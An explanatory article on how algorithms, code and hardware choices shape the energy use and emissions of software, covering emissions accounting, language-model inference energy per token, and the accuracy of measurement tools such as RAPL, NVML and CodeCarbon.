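# How algorithms and code affect the energy use and emissions of software

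## From program to electricity to emissions

The energy use of software is the electricity that computers draw while running a program, plus the electricity used to cool and power the buildings that house them. The emissions of software are the greenhouse gases from generating that electricity, plus a share of those from making the hardware. A program's instructions determine how much arithmetic a chip performs, how much data it moves and how long it stays busy. Two programs that give the same answer can differ greatly in all three. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to International Energy Agency figures reproduced in *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026).

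### Power, energy and idling

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A watt is one joule per second, so a machine that draws 100 watts for an hour uses 100 watt-hours (Wh), or 360,000 joules. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on a household electricity bill. Single requests to a computer service use much less than that. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) put the energy used by the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant at 0.24 Wh, or 864 joules, which would run a 100-watt television for just under nine seconds.

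Energy is average power multiplied by time, so lowering the power does not save energy if the job then takes much longer. Ding, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Energy Efficiency of High Throughput Computing*, ran the same particle-physics simulation on an Intel server, once with the processor adjusting its clock speed as usual and once with the clock held at its minimum. The slow run drew less power but took three times as long, and it used more than 0.5 kWh, compared with 0.25 kWh for the ordinary run.

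The slow run did badly because of idle power. That server drew 251 watts when idle and 460 watts at full load, while an AMD server in the same tests drew 204 and 310. Both servers used more than half of their full-load power before any program started, and a slow job draws that idle power for longer.

The energy saved by faster code also depends on what the machine does after the program finishes. If a programmer halves the running time of an hour-long job that keeps the Intel server at full load, and the operator uses the spare half hour for other work or switches the machine off, the job's energy falls from 460 Wh to 230 Wh. If the server sits idle instead, it still uses about 356 Wh over the hour, so the saving is only 23%.

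Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, can draw much more power with a program loaded than without one, even when the program is doing almost nothing. For *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) logged 756 GPUs in a university cluster every second for a month. One common type, the L40S, drew about 35 watts with no program loaded and around 110 watts with a nearly idle one. In a separate test, the power had still not dropped after 2,048 seconds of inactivity. An AI service has to keep its model loaded to answer quickly, so an L40S running one draws around 110 watts whenever requests are sparse.

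An estimate of a program's energy use can count the power of the whole machine or subtract the idle power first. *Measure Once, Model Everywhere* (2026), which presents a method for estimating the energy of web requests, lists this among the choices that any such estimate involves. On the Intel server that Ding and colleagues used, one simulation at its default settings added about 90 watts to a baseline of about 250 watts. The job therefore draws about 340 watts if the whole machine is counted, but only about 90 if the baseline is subtracted. Counting the whole machine makes sense if the server is on only for that job, while subtracting the baseline makes sense if the server would have been on anyway.

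### The accounting identity

Getting from a program to its emissions takes one line of arithmetic:

*emissions = (number of uses × energy per use at the machine × PUE × carbon intensity) + a share of embodied emissions*

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Embodied emissions come from making and transporting the hardware and constructing the buildings.

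The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification*, also the international standard ISO/IEC 21031, uses nearly the same formula but divides by the number of uses, which gives a rate such as grams per request. The formula above keeps the number of uses because a rate can fall while total emissions rise.

To illustrate the identity with invented numbers, suppose a service answers a million requests a day. Each request occupies a server for 3.6 seconds, and the server draws 1,000 watts, so a request uses 3,600 joules, or 1 Wh. The servers therefore use 1,000 kWh a day. With a PUE of 1.2, the data center uses 1,200 kWh, which emits 480 kg on a grid at 400 grams per kWh. Suppose also that making each server emitted 2,000 kg and that it will run for 40,000 hours, about four and a half years. That adds 50 grams per hour of use. The million requests take 1,000 server-hours,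 so their share of the embodied emissions is 50 kg. The day's total is 530 kg, or about half a gram per request.

Now change one thing at a time, with the last row changing two:

| Change | Electricity, kWh a day | Emissions from electricity, kg | Embodied share, kg | Total, kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,200 | 480 | 50 | 530 |
| Code runs in half the time | 600 | 240 | 25 | 265 |
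| Same running time at half the power | 600 | 240 | 50 | 290 |
| PUE falls from 1.2 to 1.1 | 1,100 | 440 | 50 | 490 |
| Carbon intensity falls from 400 to 200 | 1,200 | 240 | 50 | 290 |
| Requests double | 2,400 | 960 | 100 | 1,060 |
| Code runs in half the time and requests double | 1,200 | 480 | 50 | 530 |

Faster code lowers emissions slightly more than a cleaner grid does here, because using less machine time per request also reduces each request's share of the emissions from making the hardware. In the last row, the total is unchanged despite the programmer's improvements. This is the concern behind the rebound effect, the part of a saving that is lost when cheaper use leads to more use.

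### What the factors look like in practice

PUE has the least room to improve. The Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an average of 1.52 across the sites in its 2026 survey, or 1.36 when weighted by size, and new facilities routinely achieve 1.3 or lower. Google's fleet averages 1.09, according to Elsworth and colleagues. Moving a program from the average site to Google's would cut its electricity use by 28% without changing the code, but almost no further gain is possible because PUE cannot go below 1. PUE also doesn't measure whether the computing is useful, so a data center full of idle servers can have an excellent PUE.

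The carbon intensity of electricity varies widely between regions. The world average in 2025 was 435 grams of CO2 per kWh, according to the International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* (2026), with the European Union at 170, China at 530 and India at 695. The same program on identical machines therefore emits about four times as much in India as in the EU. The agency expects the world average to fall to 360 by 2030, so part of any fall in software emissions by then will come from cleaner electricity.

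Carbon intensity can also be measured in more than one way. *Ichnos+* (2026), a tool for estimating the footprint of scientific computing, distinguishes average intensity, which covers all the power stations running at a given time, from marginal intensity, which covers only those that respond to extra demand. Marginal intensity seems the better fit for working out what a software change saved, because a saving affects the stations that respond to changes in demand.

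Clean-power purchases create a bigger gap between emissions figures. Location-based accounting uses the emissions rate of the grid where the machines run, while market-based accounting gives the company credit for its clean-energy contracts. Google's 2024 figures were 345 grams per kWh by location and 94 by market. The 0.24 Wh Gemini prompt, which already includes the building's overhead, therefore comes to 0.083 grams by location and 0.023 by market. The Green Software Foundation allows only location-based figures in its score, which seems right for comparing programs because a power contract is not a property of the code.

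The best public figures for embodied emissions are for AI chips. In *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025) traced five of Google's own processors from raw material to disposal. One TPU v6e, including its share of the host computer and the building, has embodied emissions of 692 kg. Over an assumed six-year life, its electricity adds 5,759 kg under location-based accounting or 2,141 kg under market-based accounting, so embodied emissions make up 11% or 24% of the total, respectively. NVIDIA reports 2,274 kg for a board with eight of its B200 GPUs, about half of it from memory chips. That figure excludes the rest of the server and any emissions after the board leaves the factory.

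Embodied emissions are usually allocated by time. In the SCI specification's worked example, reserving a device with 1,000 kg of embodied emissions and a four-year life for one hour accounts for about 28 grams. Using less machine time reduces a program's share, and the reduction can be large. Elsworth and colleagues report that emissions outside purchased electricity, mostly from hardware, fell by a factor of 36 per median Gemini prompt in the year to May 2025, which they attribute to fewer machine-hours per prompt.

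Assigning a smaller share of a server's manufacturing (embodied) emissions to a program doesn't reduce total emissions unless somebody buys fewer machines, because the emissions from making existing servers have already occurred. *Reconciling Bottom-Up Metrics with Top-Down Reporting for Cloud Carbon Accounting* (2026) discusses a "sunk-carbon fallacy", in which an operator sends work to an inefficient server because its embodied share looks low. This uses more electricity without reducing the emissions from manufacturing.

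### Who controls what

Programmers control the algorithm, the model architecture, the training procedure, the implementation and the serving software (the layer that queues requests and sends them to the chips). All five affect energy per use and machine time. The chip's designers determine how much energy an operation takes and how much power the chip draws when idle. The data center operator controls PUE, and carbon intensity depends mostly on the grid.

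Software also affects how efficiently hardware runs and how clean its electricity is. A new chip saves energy only if the software keeps it busy. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared NVIDIA's B200 with the older H100 on language models running at the same response speed. The newer chip used less energy in 88% of the comparisons, but in one of the others it used 53% more. Programmers can also reduce emissions by scheduling work for hours or regions with cleaner power, which the Green Software Foundation calls carbon awareness. This requires spare capacity. At the British research data centre that Ding and colleagues studied, the machines were over 92% busy around the clock, so little work could be shifted.

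Comparing emissions alone would make BLOOM's training look far more efficient relative to GPT-3's than it was, because emissions also depend on the electricity grid. The two language models are almost exactly the same size. Rottenberg and colleagues list estimates of 502 tonnes of emissions for training GPT-3 and 25 for BLOOM, before adding building overhead. Emissions therefore differed twentyfold, but electricity use differed only threefold, at 1,287 megawatt-hours for GPT-3 and 433 for BLOOM. Most of the remaining difference comes from the grid, which emitted 429 grams per kWh for GPT-3 and 57 for BLOOM.

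### The vocabulary of language models

Much of the recent evidence concerns language models, programs that take in text and produce a likely continuation. A model's parameters are the numbers inside it, often hundreds of billions. Training is the one-off computation that sets those numbers from data, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Training uses a lot of electricity in total, but little per request if the model is heavily used. Rottenberg and colleagues compare an outside estimate of 7,200 megawatt-hours for training OpenAI's GPT-4 with 2.5 billion ChatGPT queries a day at 0.3 Wh each. On those rough figures, answering queries for ten days uses more electricity than training did.

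Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, and in decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. Decode usually uses most of the energy, so the energy for a response is roughly the number of tokens written multiplied by the energy per token. Both can increase at once. Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a single B200 chip. In ordinary conversation it wrote 627 tokens on average at 0.151 joules each, or 95 joules a response. On graduate-level science questions, where it reasons at length before answering, it wrote 7,035 tokens at 0.312 joules each, or 2,192 joules a response, 23 times as much.

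Batch size is the number of requests a processor handles together. Larger batches usually use less energy per token because the requests share the chip's idle power and each read of the model's parameters from memory. However, each user waits longer.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. One Qwen model has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion at a time, which reduces the arithmetic accordingly, though the machine must still hold all 235 billion in memory. Quantization stores or computes numbers with fewer bits, for instance 8 instead of 16. This saves memory and some arithmetic, but it adds conversion steps and may reduce accuracy.

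### Where the evidence comes from

Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the identity. Researchers can use theory to work out how large a saving could be before running any code, by counting operations and data movements. In a laboratory experiment, a researcher changes one thing, keeps the task and machine fixed, and measures the energy per use. This isolates the cause, but the conditions may not resemble those of a busy service. Case reports from engineers who changed live software can show that a saving is possible in practice, but they are weak evidence of how common such savings are, since few people write up changes that had no effect.

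Measurements from working data centres can show how much energy a real service uses per request, and can include idle machines and cooling. But many things change in a data centre at once, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a change in energy use. Studies of demand examine how many times software is used and how that number responds when computing gets cheaper. Totals for companies and for the world are the only direct check on whether savings per use have kept up with growth in use, but they provide little evidence of the reasons.

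## What theory predicts about energy savings

### Counting operations

The simplest way to compare two algorithms without running them is to count how many operations each needs as its input grows. To sort a list of n items, a naive method compares every item with every other, which takes on the order of n² comparisons. Merge sort repeatedly splits the list in half and merges the sorted pieces, which takes about n log₂ n. For a million items, n² is a trillion and n log₂ n is about 20 million, so the naive method does about 50,000 times as much work. For ten items it does only about three times as much, and merge sort's overhead can cancel the savings.

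To write each new token, a language model needs intermediate results for every earlier token. A naive program recomputes them all at each step, so writing 1,000 tokens from scratch means processing 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 tokens. A better program saves the results in a key-value (KV) cache and processes only 1,000, about 500 times fewer. But *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, notes that nobody uses the naive method in practice, so operators can't gain this theoretical saving over the programs they already run.

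### Why operations are a poor proxy for joules

Operation counts would convert neatly into energy if every operation cost the same and nothing else drew power. A more realistic model has three terms. *Projections of achievable performance for Weather & Climate Dwarfs* (2019) uses this one for weather-forecasting code:

*energy = operations × energy per operation + bytes moved × energy per byte + running time × constant power*

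Fetching data from memory often takes much more energy than doing arithmetic. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) cites measurements by the engineer Mark Horowitz that put one arithmetic operation at 0.4 to 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip at 1,300 to 2,600. Those figures are for an old generation of chips. For a newer chip, the paper gives 1.31 picojoules for a 32-bit operation and 250 to 450 for an access to high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in AI hardware. The memory access still takes about 200 to 340 times as much energy as the operation. An algorithm that does twice the arithmetic with half the memory traffic can therefore use less energy.

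The last term includes idle power, so it shrinks only if the program finishes sooner. If a program spends its time waiting for memory, removing half its arithmetic leaves this term unchanged.

Running a processor faster can also increase the energy a job uses. A higher clock speed usually requires a higher voltage, and the energy of each operation rises roughly with the square of the voltage. If a fast mode runs a job 1.2 times as fast but draws 1.5 times the power, the job uses 25% more energy. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of a small NVIDIA computer for use outside data centres, therefore uses separate values for the energy per operation and per byte in each of the machine's power modes.

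### Arithmetic intensity

Which of the three terms matters most depends on a program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte it moves. The matching ratio for a chip is its peak operations per second divided by its memory bandwidth, the bytes per second it can read or write. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, NVIDIA's H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, a ratio of about 295 operations per byte.

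A program with a lower intensity than that is memory-bound on an H100. The arithmetic units are idle while data arrives, so removing arithmetic does not make the program faster. A program with a higher intensity is compute-bound, and removing memory traffic does not make it faster. For example, multiplying two long lists of numbers pair by pair and summing the results takes two operations for every four bytes. That is an intensity of 0.5, so the calculation is heavily memory-bound.

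Arithmetic and memory traffic balance at a different intensity for energy than for time. *Report on energy-efficiency evaluation of several NWP model configurations* (2019), also about weather models, gives an example in which the two take equal time at 3.6 operations per byte but use equal energy at 14. On that machine, a program that does 7 operations per byte is compute-bound, yet its memory traffic uses twice as much energy as its arithmetic. Reducing that traffic would save energy without making the program faster.

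Operators can sometimes adjust the machine to the program instead, by changing the chip's clock speed and voltage. In the simple model used in *Evaluation of DVFS techniques on modern HPC processors and accelerators* (2017), energy is lowest when the chip's ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed matches the program's intensity. For a memory-bound program, this means slowing the arithmetic units until they no longer wait for data.

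### Energy per generated token

Generating text with a language model is usually memory-bound. At each step, the chip reads all the model's weights (its parameters) from memory and uses each one for a multiplication and an addition per request. With a single request and 16-bit weights, the chip does two operations for every two bytes it reads, an intensity of 1 operation per byte. With a batch of B requests, the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all B requests, so the intensity is about B.

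Each request stores its context in its own KV cache, and the chip must read the whole cache to generate that request's next token. A larger batch adds more caches to read, so batching does not reduce the data read from them per request. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that this part of the work remains memory-bound at any batch size.

The time for one step is therefore at least the bytes read divided by the bandwidth:

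*step time = (weight bytes + B × context bytes per request) ÷ bandwidth*

Each step produces B tokens. Multiplying the time by the chip's power and dividing by B gives the energy per token:

*energy per token = (power ÷ bandwidth) × (weight bytes ÷ B + context bytes per request)*

This example uses a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits, so each step reads 16 GB of weights. It assumes an H100 with a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and a constant power draw of 700 watts, so reading each gigabyte takes 0.209 joules. The model has the layout of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose cache takes up 131 kilobytes per token of context. Each request has 1,000 tokens of context, so its cache takes up 0.131 GB.

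At batch size 1, the chip reads 16.13 GB to generate a token, which takes 4.8 milliseconds and 3.37 joules. The arithmetic alone would take 0.016 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are busy about 0.3% of the time. At batch size 64, the chip reads 0.381 GB per token: 0.25 GB for the token's share of the weights and still 0.131 GB for its context. Each token then takes 0.080 joules. Batching therefore cuts the energy per token by a factor of 42, but each user waits about 50% longer for the next token.

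The formula also gives the effect of other changes:

| Model and context | Joules per token, batch 1 | Joules per token, batch 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 16 bits, 1,000 tokens of context | 3.37 | 0.080 |
| Half the parameters, same context size in bytes | 1.70 | 0.054 |
| 8-bit weights, 16-bit context | 1.70 | 0.054 |
| 8-bit weights and 8-bit context | 1.69 | 0.040 |
| 16 bits, 4,000 tokens of context | 3.45 | 0.162 |

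Halving the parameters has the same effect here as halving the bits per parameter, because both halve the bytes of weights. Either change nearly halves the energy at batch size 1 but saves only 33% at batch size 64, where the context makes up a third of the data read. By contrast, quadrupling the context length adds 2% to the energy at batch size 1 and doubles it at batch size 64.

Long contexts also limit how many requests fit in a batch. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, but 64 requests with 8,000 tokens each would need 83 GB, including the model's weights. At 32,000 tokens each, only 15 requests fit, and the energy per token is 1.10 joules, 14 times as much as for 64 requests with short contexts. This limit matters more as models reason at length before answering. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) describes contexts growing from thousands of tokens towards a million.

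Shrinking the cache should therefore save a lot of energy on a busy server. How To Scale Your Model uses the example of Llama 2 13B, an older model with a large cache, running on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips with 8,192 tokens of context. Raising the batch size from 1 to 240 increases the theoretical output only 4.8-fold. If groups of five attention heads (the parts of the model that look back at earlier tokens) shared one set of stored results, the cache would be a fifth of the size and the gain would be 19-fold. At constant power, energy per token would fall by the same factors. In practice, the large-cache version would run out of memory at batch sizes above 16.

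Estimates for mixture-of-experts models need more care because different requests may use different parameters. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model uses a quarter of its weights for each token. At batch size 1, it reads 4 GB and uses 0.86 joules per token. If each request picks its quarter at random, eight requests together need about 90% of the weights, and 64 need practically all of them. By then most of the saving on memory traffic is gone, but each token still takes only a quarter of the arithmetic. The saving on arithmetic starts to matter at batch sizes in the hundreds, where an ordinary model would be compute-bound. For this reason, Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, warn against dividing the active parameters by the whole batch.

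Reading a prompt takes much less energy per token than writing an answer. The chip processes all the prompt's tokens in one pass over the weights, so a 1,000-token prompt has an intensity of around 1,000 and is compute-bound. At the H100's peak speed, processing it would take 16 milliseconds and 11 joules, or 0.011 joules per token. That is about 1/300 of the energy needed to write a token at batch size 1, and about 1/7 at batch size 64.

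### How far to trust the formula

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the chip draws a constant 700 watts. Current high-bandwidth memory (HBM3e) uses 3.44 picojoules per bit, according to *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a new AI processor. Reading 16 GB would therefore take 0.44 joules, and the arithmetic for one token would take about 0.02 joules. The rest of the estimated 3.3 joules has to cover moving data across the chip and the power the chip draws regardless of activity. Some of it may also be error, since a chip that is waiting for memory may draw less than its maximum power.

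Energy use also depends on the type of memory. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) calculates that fetching a 7-billion-parameter model's 14 GB of weights from LPDDR5, a memory type common in phones, takes 2.24 joules, and describes this as a minimum that more efficient computing cannot lower. That minimum applies to each step, but software can serve many requests in one step. With 64 requests, fetching the weights would take 0.035 joules per token.

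Niu and colleagues tested a closely related formula on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their formula has separate terms for the weights, the context and the running time, each with a fitted coefficient. They first checked the byte counts on NVIDIA's GH200, which has a GPU of the same generation as the H100, and found that actual memory reads were within about 0.2% of the calculated total on average. For a 7-billion-parameter model on that chip, the fitted coefficients were 0.119 joules per gigabyte of weights, 0.180 joules per gigabyte of context, and 140 watts for the duration of the step. At the H100's bandwidth, including the 140 watts brings the energy to 0.16 joules per gigabyte of weights and 0.22 per gigabyte of context. The simple formula's 0.21 is in the right range, but it probably overstates the energy used to read weights by about 30%.

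In 374 runs that Niu and colleagues had not used for fitting, the average energy under each set of conditions was within 3.73% of the prediction. However, the predictions used measured running times, so they were not forecasts from the design alone. The measured times matter because counting bytes cannot reveal every slowdown. With 12 requests on the 7-billion-parameter model, lengthening the context from about 6,000 to 10,000 tokens raised the bytes read per token by roughly 15%, but energy rose by 89%, from 0.323 to 0.609 joules. The timings suggest that the serving software switched to a slower way of launching work once a request passed 8,192 tokens.

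The formula implies that quantizing weights to 8 bits saves the largest share of energy at small batch sizes, but Chung and colleagues measured the reverse. The extra conversion work outweighed the benefit until batches were large. The prediction for batching has held up better, at least in direction. The same study found that larger batches could cut energy per token three- to fivefold.

### The SweetSpot model

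SweetSpot is an attempt to predict how energy depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer. Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *SweetSpot*, count the operations and memory accesses in every matrix multiplication a model performs. Reading a prompt of *p* tokens gives a term in *p* and another in *p*², because the model relates each token of the prompt to the others. Writing *a* tokens gives a term in *a*, one in *p* × *a* and one in *a*², because the context grows by one token at every step. Dividing the total by *a* gives the energy per token written:

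*E = θ₀ + θ₁p²/a + θ₂p + θ₃p/a + θ₄a + θ₅/a*

The θs are constants to fit from measurements. Terms divided by *a* shrink as the answer gets longer, since more tokens share the cost of reading the prompt, while θ₄*a* grows with the accumulating context. Energy per token is therefore lowest at an intermediate length:

*a\* = √((θ₁p² + θ₃p + θ₅) ÷ θ₄)*

The researchers ran 13 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on H100s, with 49 combinations of prompt and answer lengths from 64 to 4,096 tokens. Fitted to each model separately, the formula had a mean error of 1.79%, compared with 31% to 130% for four simpler formulas. The most efficient combinations were 64-token prompts with answers of 128 to 256 tokens. On average, each model's best combination produced 33 times as many tokens per joule as its worst, which was always a long prompt with a short answer.

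The close fit is good evidence for the shape of the curve but weak evidence about its cause. A version that counted only arithmetic also fit closely, with an error of 2.27%, because it has the same terms except for θ₅/*a*. Fitting the constants therefore cannot separate the energy used by arithmetic from the energy used by memory traffic. The formula also omits batch size, which had a large effect in the experiments.

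The 33-fold range is also not a saving that an operator could achieve by tuning. Summarising a long document needs a long prompt and a short answer, and padding the summary would lower the energy per token but raise the total. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) explains this by splitting a request's energy into a fixed part and a part for each token written. A longer answer spreads the fixed part over more tokens but always adds to the total. An answer far longer than the optimum uses more energy both per token and in total. With a 64-token prompt, Llama 3.2 1B wrote 121 tokens per joule for 256-token answers and 52 for 4,096-token answers, so the longer answer used about 79 joules compared with 2.1, or 37 times the energy for 16 times the text.

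SweetSpot's formula was much less accurate when it wasn't fitted to each model separately. In *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), including several of the SweetSpot researchers, fitted one set of constants to twelve of the models and used it to predict the energy use of the thirteenth, repeating this for each model in turn. SweetSpot's formula was off by 69% on average. Their new formula, SIMPLE, was off by 13% with only four constants, because it includes the model's width, its number of layers and the number of attention heads that share stored context. For a model shaped like Llama 3.1 8B, SIMPLE predicts that energy would fall from about 150 to 60 millijoules per token if groups of seven heads shared stored context instead of each head keeping its own.

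AI agents work through tasks in many steps and accumulate long prompts. SIMPLE predicts that a request takes 13 times as much energy when the typical prompt grows from around 1,000 tokens to 68,000. Reusing saved results for the repeated part of the prompt cuts the energy needed to read it by 93%, but the request still uses 4.8 times as much energy as an ordinary one because the model must refer back to the long context for every token it writes. SIMPLE's derivation implies that longer prompts take more energy, but the exact multiples are much less certain because SIMPLE was fitted only to data from prompts of up to 4,096 tokens.

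### Partial improvements and one-off costs

A large improvement to a small part of a program has little effect on the whole. If a fraction *f* of the energy goes to one part, and a programmer makes that part *s* times as efficient, the whole improves by a factor of

*1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)*

Amdahl's law, which computer scientists normally apply to running time, also limits energy savings. If one part of a program uses 20% of the energy, making that part ten times more efficient improves the whole program's efficiency by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.02), or 1.22. Eliminating that part entirely would improve it by a factor of only 1.25. The same limit applies to a whole data centre. Chung and colleagues estimate that AI chips use 50% to 70% of a data centre's energy, so software that halves the chips' energy use and changes nothing else cuts the total by 25% to 35%.

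Some improvements also cost energy to make. Training a smaller model for longer, for instance, uses more electricity at the start in order to use less for each answer. The number of uses needed to recover the cost is

*break-even uses = one-off energy cost ÷ energy saved per use*

If extra training uses 500 megawatt-hours and saves 0.05 watt-hours per response, it breaks even after 10 billion responses. A service with 2.5 billion requests a day, the figure quoted earlier for ChatGPT, would get there in four days. A service with a million requests a day would need 27 years and would almost certainly have replaced the model by then.

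To compare emissions, both quantities must be multiplied by the carbon intensity of the grid that supplies each. If the extra training runs on a grid at 50 grams per kWh and the responses run on a grid at 400, the break-even point falls from 10 billion responses to 1.25 billion.

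## How software energy is measured

The common instruments for measuring software's energy use differ in which equipment they cover and how often they take a reading. Some of their errors are larger than the savings researchers use them to detect.

### Meters outside the machine

A wall meter sits between the socket and the plug and records all the electricity the computer draws, including power supply losses and what the fans use, so researchers use it as the reference for checking other tools. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (Fischer, 2025) notes that basic models cost under €10. These usually have no data output, so Fischer pointed a camera at the display and used software to read the digits.

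A wall meter measures only the total power of the whole machine. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, attached a calibrated meter to a server with four H100 GPUs, then subtracted the power reported by the sensors inside the chips. That left 783 watts when the server was idle and 941 watts when a stress test loaded its processors and memory. Subtracting the idle figure from the meter's reading during a busy run could therefore attribute to the GPUs up to 158 watts used by other equipment.

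Data centre operators can read power from the servers' own power supplies instead. Elsworth and colleagues did this for Google's Gemini. They multiplied the hourly average power of the AI chips and their host computers by the time each machine was assigned to a model, then divided by the number of prompts. Hourly averages are good enough for a total over a day or more, but too coarse for a short job. The management controllers in many ordinary servers have the same problem, because they usually take only one reading every five minutes, according to Kocher and colleagues.

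### RAPL: counters inside the processor

Running Average Power Limit (RAPL) is an interface that Intel introduced in 2011 for monitoring and limiting a processor's power. AMD added a very similar one in 2017. RAPL keeps running totals of the energy used, so a tool reads the total before and after a program runs and takes the difference. The totals typically update every millisecond, according to *On the energy efficiency of sparse matrix computations on multi-GPU clusters* (2025).

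Earlier validation studies found RAPL's readings fairly accurate, so Raffin and Trystram (2024), in *Dissecting the software-based measurement of CPU energy consumption*, looked for errors in the software that reads them. A common problem is that it's unclear which hardware a reading covers. RAPL reports separate totals for "domains", and some domains contain others. The "package" total already includes the "core" total, so adding them counts the cores twice. AMD's first four Zen generations have no domain for memory. On three recent laptops, readings from a domain named "psys" matched those from a wall meter, but servers don't have this domain.

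A more serious problem is that the counter restarts from zero when it fills up, which takes about 60 seconds under heavy load. The processor gives no signal when this happens. If a tool reads the counter only at the start and end of a ten-minute job, and the counter has restarted ten times, it will report less than a tenth of the energy used. Raffin and Trystram found overflow bugs in many tools, some of them still unfixed. Testers can easily miss the bug because a lightly loaded laptop takes much longer to fill the counter. Tools can avoid the error by reading the counter more often than it can fill and adding its maximum value whenever a reading is lower than the one before.

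### NVML: sensors on the graphics card

The NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) lets programs read the power sensor on an NVIDIA GPU, and the command-line tool nvidia-smi displays the same data. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested more than 70 GPUs and checked 20 of them against an external meter wired between the power supply and the card. On the A100 and H100, the sensor measures power for only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. For one program that ran for 325 milliseconds on an A100, the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts.

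Yang and colleagues then measured nine ordinary workloads. When they ran each one once and used the raw readings, the energy figure was off by 39% on average. A more careful procedure reduced the error to 4.9%. Most of the remaining error came from the sensor's resistors, which make each card read consistently high or low by up to about 5%. Comparisons between two programs on the same card are therefore reliable, but a difference of up to 10% between two cards could come entirely from their sensors.

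The way a tool queries the sensor also affects accuracy. Kocher and colleagues trained 500 image-recognition models and asked nvidia-smi for ten readings a second. In 39% of the passes through the training data, they got no more than ten readings in about 12 seconds, instead of about 120. The energy figures for single passes correlated with the external meter's at only 0.64. Querying NVML directly raised the correlation to 0.99.

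### Why short operations disappear

In the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100, generating one token took 4.8 milliseconds. If a GPU draws 100 watts while waiting and 500 watts during a 5-millisecond operation, the operation uses 2.5 joules. The H100's default power reading is an average over the past second, which the operation raises by only 2 watts, to 102 watts. Multiplying 102 watts by 5 milliseconds gives 0.51 joules, about a fifth of the true figure. The alternative "instant" reading covers 25 milliseconds in every 100, so it has only a 30% chance of capturing any of the operation.

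The usual remedy is to repeat the operation many times and divide the total energy by the number of repetitions. Yang and colleagues recommend 32 repetitions or at least five seconds of running, in four separate trials, discarding the readings taken while power is still rising. Repetition can fail if each run takes about 100 milliseconds, because the sensor then measures the same quarter of the work every time. In their tests of this on an A100, the errors had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Inserting a few 25-millisecond pauses, so that the sensor measured different parts of the work, reduced the standard deviation to below 5%.

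NVML also has a cumulative energy counter on data centre GPUs, though many workstation and consumer cards lack it. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* uses the counter because one-second averages are too coarse for short bursts of text generation. *MelT* (2026), which concerns audio processing, found that the counter agreed with power multiplied by time to within 1.0%. Both figures come from the card itself, so their agreement doesn't rule out a sensor error.

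Researchers disagree about how far to trust this counter. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) treats it as exact for its purposes, while *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) warns that it has the same 75% gap as the power readings. Yang and colleagues tested the power readings, so their results don't settle whether the counter has this gap. Long, repeated runs are safer either way.

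### CodeCarbon and Zeus

CodeCarbon is a free library that estimates the energy and emissions of a Python program while it runs. By default, it reads GPU power from NVML and processor power from RAPL every 15 seconds, and it estimates memory power. Fischer compared it with a wall meter on a workstation running 30 image classifiers and 20 language models. CodeCarbon's figures were consistently 20–30% too low. A simpler tool, the ML Emissions Calculator, multiplies running time by a fixed power rating, and its estimates ranged from 40% too low to 40% too high. When the image classifiers ran on the processor alone, both tools' errors were more than ten times as large for nearly every model.

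Kocher and colleagues found a smaller error for CodeCarbon, at most 10.3%, partly because two errors happened to offset each other. CodeCarbon assumed 3 watts for every 8 gigabytes of memory, or 750 watts for their server, but the memory was actually drawing 12 watts. This 738-watt overestimate nearly cancelled out the roughly 800 watts drawn by other equipment that CodeCarbon leaves out. On a workstation with much less memory, the overestimate is too small to offset much, which probably explains part of the larger error in Fischer's tests.

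A constant bias would not matter much when comparing two programs, but one that varies between 20% and 30% can produce a false saving. If two programs each use 100 joules and CodeCarbon reports 80 for one and 70 for the other, the second appears to use 12.5% less energy than the first.

Zeus is a measurement library from the ML.ENERGY project at the University of Michigan. A programmer marks the start and end of a stretch of code, and Zeus returns the energy used in between. The CPU sends work to the GPU and continues without waiting for it to finish, so an immediate reading would leave out unfinished GPU work. Zeus therefore synchronises the two before reading. Like CodeCarbon, it relies on the chips' own sensors and doesn't measure fans or power supplies.

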